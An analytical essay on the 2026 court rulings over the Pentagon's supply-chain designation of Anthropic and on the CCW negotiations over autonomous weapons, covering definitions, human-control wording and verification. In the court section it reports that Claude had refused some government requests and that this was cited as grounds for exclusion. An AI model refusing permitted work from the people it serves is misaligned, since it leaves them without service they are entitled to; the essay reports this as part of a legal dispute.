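On 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the designations let the government bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

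Anthropic won in California on 27 August. The law at issue there concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat of this kind and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". The government had also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do business with it, even unrelated business. According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, Lin permanently blocked these measures but let the Pentagon stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

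The appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on 25 September, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. The majority therefore did not require proof that Anthropic meant harm. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

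Parts of the government's evidence were weak. It had abandoned a claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. The majority also cited Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms, and cases in which Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. But the judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and they resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

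The two courts also explained the same events differently. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority in Washington attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. Each explanation is plausible for a different measure. Keeping Claude out of defence contracts is consistent with a fear that it might refuse an order. Stopping contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic does not make military systems more reliable, so it looks much more like punishment.

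The rulings block one of the designations against Anthropic and leave the other in force. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling in Washington. Mondaq notes that contractors must remove Anthropic's products only if a defence contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### How far each limit reaches

A Pentagon directive applies to every weapon within its scope that the department develops or uses, whoever wrote the software. But it is the department's own rule, so the secretary can rewrite it. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the department itself decides whether a weapon has passed.

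A supplier's limit stays in place when a new secretary takes office, but it covers only that supplier's product. The Pentagon can buy another language model, and a drone can recognise vehicles without Claude, using a much smaller program. The limit may also be narrower than it sounds, because the Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with no person in or on the loop. Under that definition, a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons would allow a weapon that picks its own target and fires unless a person stops it, even though the directive classes it as autonomous. The new targeting doctrine envisages systems of roughly this kind, in which AI acts and a person monitors.

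A limit on fully autonomous weapons would also not have protected the school in Minab, whatever part Claude played in Maven, because people approved the strike. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone who supervises several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time.

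Suppliers now also have more to lose by insisting on limits. Under the June memorandum, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. Crowell & Moring read this as aimed at companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products. The text refers to the ability to block, disable or change a system, so it might not cover a purely contractual limit. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the appeals court's reasoning could apply to other American companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs. A company that depends on defence contracts will probably think carefully before asking for restrictions.

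A law would be harder to remove than a directive and would cover every supplier. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. These rules will bind the Pentagon only if Congress passes them and either the president signs them or Congress overrides his veto.

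Even then, the Pentagon would have to provide the staff and money to carry them out. Federal law already requires it to run a centre for protecting civilians. In May 2026 its inspector general reported that the department's wider programme to reduce civilian harm had lost staff, funding for a platform to manage data on such harm had ended, and the senior committee in charge had stopped meeting.

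## The negotiations on a treaty in Geneva

Unlike the Pentagon's directive, a treaty would bind every state that joined it. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The convention already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and supporters of a treaty want to add one on autonomous weapons.

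The first meetings were informal. In 2016 the parties created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for a two-tier approach, which would ban weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. States still disagree about which weapons to ban.

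The UN General Assembly does not need consensus, so one state cannot block a resolution there. It passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The second led to two days of talks in New York, where 96 states could also discuss matters that the CCW largely leaves out, such as use by police. In the third, the assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete the group's text "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

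For 2024 to 2026, the CCW (2025) instructed the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Diplomats could therefore discuss the content of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft, which delegates revised over 30 days of formal meetings. The group adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026.

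### A description based on capability

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, in its draft of December 2025, described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still fits this description if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if an army uses it only to destroy objects.

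States had argued over almost every word of the description. India, Japan and Singapore wanted it to include identifying, selecting and engaging, because they feared that without "identify" it would cover guided missiles. Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the description too narrow. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal", which is in the group's title. The sentence about weapons that only destroy objects was based on a Red Cross suggestion and was meant to avoid that dispute.

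Hours before the group adopted the final text, the chair explained how he read the description of an autonomous weapon, according to a United Nations transcript. He said the test is what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On this reading, a drone that can find its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if its pilot always marks them. This is useful because nobody watching a strike can tell which setting the crew chose. But the description also covers air-defence systems that armies have used for decades, so the owners of those systems are unlikely to accept very strict rules for everything it covers.

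The chair also distinguished, almost as the American directive does, between a category of targets and a "specific group of targets" that officers have identified. A drone that can only follow the vehicle its pilot has marked would presumably fall outside the description.

Decision-support software falls outside the description too, because it does not attack anything by itself. A treaty based on this text would not have governed how Centcom used Maven before the Minab strike, or how the Israeli army used Lavender.

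### Human judgement and limits on use

The December draft would forbid the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with humanitarian law for some other reason. It would also forbid using any autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. A weapon's legality might therefore depend on where it is used.

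For all other uses, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Some states had wanted "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply that a person makes constant, analytical decisions. Others thought the human involvement needed depended on the situation. The chair's phrase was a compromise, and most states liked that it included both judgement and control. Roughly, judgement means that a person decides whether an attack is lawful, and control means that the weapon keeps to that decision.

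The draft lists ways to achieve this. States should:

- have a person assess the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission by itself, including by learning as it operates
- make sure people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
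- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Before deploying the weapon, states should also train its users, review its legality and test it, including in realistic simulations. They should repeat the review after any change that significantly affects how the weapon chooses targets. States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, and states must have internal procedures for investigating possible violations.

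Much of the draft's practical detail is recommended, with the word "should", rather than required. The draft recommends a time limit, for example, but does not firmly require one or say how long it should be, so an army that let a drone search a city for a day would not breach that recommendation. The army might still breach the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate.

### How far the clauses deal with wrong data

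Limits on area and time do not make a weapon any better at recognising targets, but they give it fewer chances to make a mistake:

expected wrongful attacks = area × time × harmless objects per km² per hour × share mistaken for targets

Suppose a weapon searches 20 square kilometres for three hours. It detects five harmless vehicles per square kilometre every hour and misidentifies 1% of them as targets. In total, it detects 300 harmless vehicles and attacks three. If its commander limits the search to five square kilometres and half an hour, it detects about 12 and attacks a harmless vehicle on roughly one mission in eight.

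A limit on the number of attacks helps when the estimated error rate is wrong. If unexpected weather raises the rate from 1% to 20%, the longer mission could lead to 60 wrongful attacks, provided the weapon had enough ammunition. A limit of two attacks would allow at most two wrongful ones, but it would also stop a weapon that had hit two real tanks and found a third.

The draft also asks states to reduce bias in data sets, which could lower the number of mislabelled objects, and to give operators displays they can understand. Its restriction on learning during a mission would make it harder for an enemy to corrupt the software with false examples.

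The draft does not require anyone to check a target against an independent source or to confirm that an old record is still correct, except through the general duty to take precautions. It also does not mention decoys, jamming or tampered data. The American directive is more specific here, because it requires tests against an enemy who adapts.

A requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable would have been the most direct answer to flawed inputs, and delegates nearly included it. In January, some delegates complained that the December draft lacked earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. By July the wording was back, along with a requirement that a weapon's workings be explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called such requirements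 essential for meaningful human control, but the group removed them during the final week.

The remaining requirement in the chair's summary is that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This is weaker than a reliability clause, because a commander can understand that a weapon is unreliable. A reliability clause without a figure would also have been vague, but it would have given other states a reason to ask how often the weapon attacks the wrong object.

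### What the group removed

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened widely supported provisions. Together with the chair's explanations, its account of the cuts gives this comparison:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with an exception for training and countermeasures | Paragraph removed |
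| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Law that weapons must comply with | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | States should ensure "due regard" | Reference removed |

The chair described the relevant law a little more broadly, as the international law "applicable in armed conflict". Neither version deals with police or border guards in peacetime.

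He explained the first cut to delegates on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already had, so he dropped the paragraph and left the matter for later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this, and Armenia wanted the text to cover the risk of weapons being passed on to others. Without the paragraph, the text concentrates on how armies use weapons that governments have already paid for.

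The wording on control also changed. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that in March the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations thought this too weak. In September the chair and the Turkish delegate both referred to "control and human judgment". If that is the adopted wording, it keeps both ideas but avoids the exact phrase the United States had rejected.

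The choice between "human control" and "human judgment" could also affect contracts. Varella quotes the alleged text of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If American officials are right that humanitarian law doesn't require it, the requirement would have to come from regulation or department policy, but the department's directive uses the term "human judgment".

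States also interpreted the agreed text differently. Switzerland described a nearly final version as the minimum basis for further work. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no legal obligations, and it does not want the text to become a step towards a binding treaty. Austria accepted the text as a basis for negotiating such a treaty.

### Weapons that target people

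The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts all others. The September text partly covers the proposed bans, because it restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but it does not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC had proposed that states neither develop nor use any weapon that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or any whose target profile represents a person.

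Its reasons include the danger to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces to want these weapons, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and it fears that armed groups and criminals would get them.

The ICRC's other proposal would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but not once it goes back to carrying civilians, and a weapon may not detect the change. Tanks rarely become civilian objects, so the limit protects people from outdated records. It does not protect them from a wrong label like the one at Minab, since a naval base is also military by nature. Earlier drafts included this limit, but it was missing by July.

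Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, similarly wants to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have drawbacks. Soldiers are lawful targets, and an army that could not send an autonomous drone against an isolated trench might shell it instead. The ban would also protect a soldier on foot but not the driver of a military truck. Some weapons would be hard to classify, such as a drone that homes in on an enemy drone pilot's handheld controller, because it targets a radio transmitter but will nearly always hit a person.

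The proposal is still justified for existing weapons, because nobody has shown that software can reliably recognise surrender or injury. If it became able to do so, the case for a permanent ban would have to rest much more on human dignity, or on the danger that the weapons would spread.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia has stated the case against new rules most directly. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that international law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence. He saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war causes. He accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

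The United States has argued that the group did not need a working definition, because humanitarian law applies to every weapon. It regards human judgement and control as useful guidance on how to obey the law, but not as legal duties in themselves. In an earlier round of talks, it opposed a paragraph of the draft partly because existing law did not require the concepts in it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3*.

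Other governments' positions are less clear. Israel and India had reservations about "context-appropriate human control and judgment", including whether people would have to exercise it during design, deployment and use alike. China told the preparatory meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies within the convention but wanted a next step that every state could accept, which could mean a binding protocol or years of further discussion.

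There are good reasons to rely on general law. It applies to weapons nobody has invented yet, while detailed rules may suit only today's machines. It also binds states that would never sign a new treaty. The duty to verify a target already existed when the United States struck the school in Minab, so restating it in another document would not by itself have made anyone check the record.

But general law leaves too much open. It forbids indiscriminate attacks but does not specify how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover, or how much testing is enough. Austria warned that without more specific rules, each country would develop its own interpretation. Pakistan argued that a safeguard should be judged by whether it deals with the challenges of this century, not by whether its wording already appears in humanitarian law. The protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent, because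 states adopted it even though general rules on suffering already applied to lasers.

If the United States is right that existing law does not require human control, states that consider such control essential need a treaty to create the duty. The ICRC, Austria and Pakistan believe the law already requires it implicitly, but they can consistently want a treaty too, because an implicit duty gives commanders little idea of what they have to do.

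### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the CCW's Review Conference, which takes place every five years. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 parties that were ready to move towards negotiations. By the end of the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined, more than 70 states supported negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among the supporters in August, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporting states in September, 70 of them parties. Those 70 were about 55% of the parties, which would have been enough to win a majority vote but was not enough under the consensus rule.

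In November, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

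The conference opened on 16 November and finished early on Saturday 21 November. It gave the group two more years to produce an instrument and left the instrument's legal nature open, though the group can recommend making it a binding protocol. The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the replacement as "develop", while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used "elaborate". These may be two translations of the same term.

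Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down".

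The conference made some progress. The group previously had to assemble elements for a possible instrument, and it now has to produce the instrument itself. Two years is also a more realistic period than one, since the elements alone took three. But Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements, and the new mandate gives neither the United States nor Russia any obvious reason to change its position. Either could still insist on a political declaration or on no agreement at all. The parties could respond before the next Review Conference, because they also meet every year and set the group's previous mandate at one of those meetings.

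### A treaty outside the convention

States that want binding rules could negotiate them elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues mention the UN General Assembly and a process outside the UN, like those that produced the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. No single state could veto such a treaty. It could ban weapons that target people, and it could cover police and border forces as well as armies.

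The main drawback of negotiating a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is that the United States and Russia would probably not join. Turkey, where STM makes the Kargu-2 drone, also opposes a binding treaty. Russia has said that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive. Most states still preferred the CCW in 2025, partly because the countries that build autonomous weapons take part in it.

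A treaty without them could still have some effect. Its members would have to change their weapons and could refuse to buy, make or transport prohibited ones. A company that sells to several countries might find it easier to build one product that meets the stricter rules. Officers from a member state might refuse to operate a banned weapon alongside an ally that had not joined. But a country fighting for survival would be unlikely to give up a useful weapon just because its enemy's neighbours had signed a treaty.

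The choice between staying in the CCW and negotiating separately depends largely on what the CCW produces by 2028. A binding protocol that the major military powers accept would be worth some concessions on its content, since those powers have many of the weapons. If the CCW produces only a declaration that repeats existing law, the same concessions would not be justified, and states would lose little by negotiating among themselves. The earlier treaties are also limited as precedents, because they ban objects that an army can count and destroy, while autonomy can be a software setting on an otherwise lawful drone.

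### Checking what the software does

The December draft does not provide for outside inspections to check whether states are obeying the treaty. States would investigate incidents internally and could voluntarily exchange information about their legal reviews. Turkey has stated on the record that the final text should not require states to share source code or training data.

Governments have a legitimate reason for this secrecy. An inspection could put soldiers in danger, because someone who studies a drone's software may learn how to fool it. Even the results of a full inspection would not stay reliable for long, because an army could install different software the next day.

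Records of individual attacks would be more useful. A drone could log its images and every command from its operator. Before anyone asked for the log, the army could deposit a digital fingerprint of it, a short code computed from its contents, with a neutral body. If someone later altered the log, it would no longer match the fingerprint, and an investigator could detect the tampering. But the investigator could not detect a log that was false from the beginning, and an army could claim to have lost inconvenient logs. An attack drone usually destroys its own memory when it explodes, and jamming can prevent it from sending the last part of the log before then.

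A captured drone can show what its software can do, but not how its crew used it. If the software can attack people without a command, that would be evidence against a state that had agreed not to develop or possess such weapons, but it would prove little against a state that had agreed only to exercise enough human judgement when using them. The proposed ban on developing weapons that target people would therefore be easier to enforce than most of the text adopted in September.

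The difficulty of verifying compliance does not rule out a treaty. States forbid soldiers to kill the wounded, even though no inspector can establish in advance that soldiers will obey. A rule can guide the lawyers who review a weapon, the engineers who design it and the officers who write orders for its use, even if other states never see the code. But an army that suspects its enemy of cheating will be tempted to cheat too, and could easily do so with a hidden software mode.
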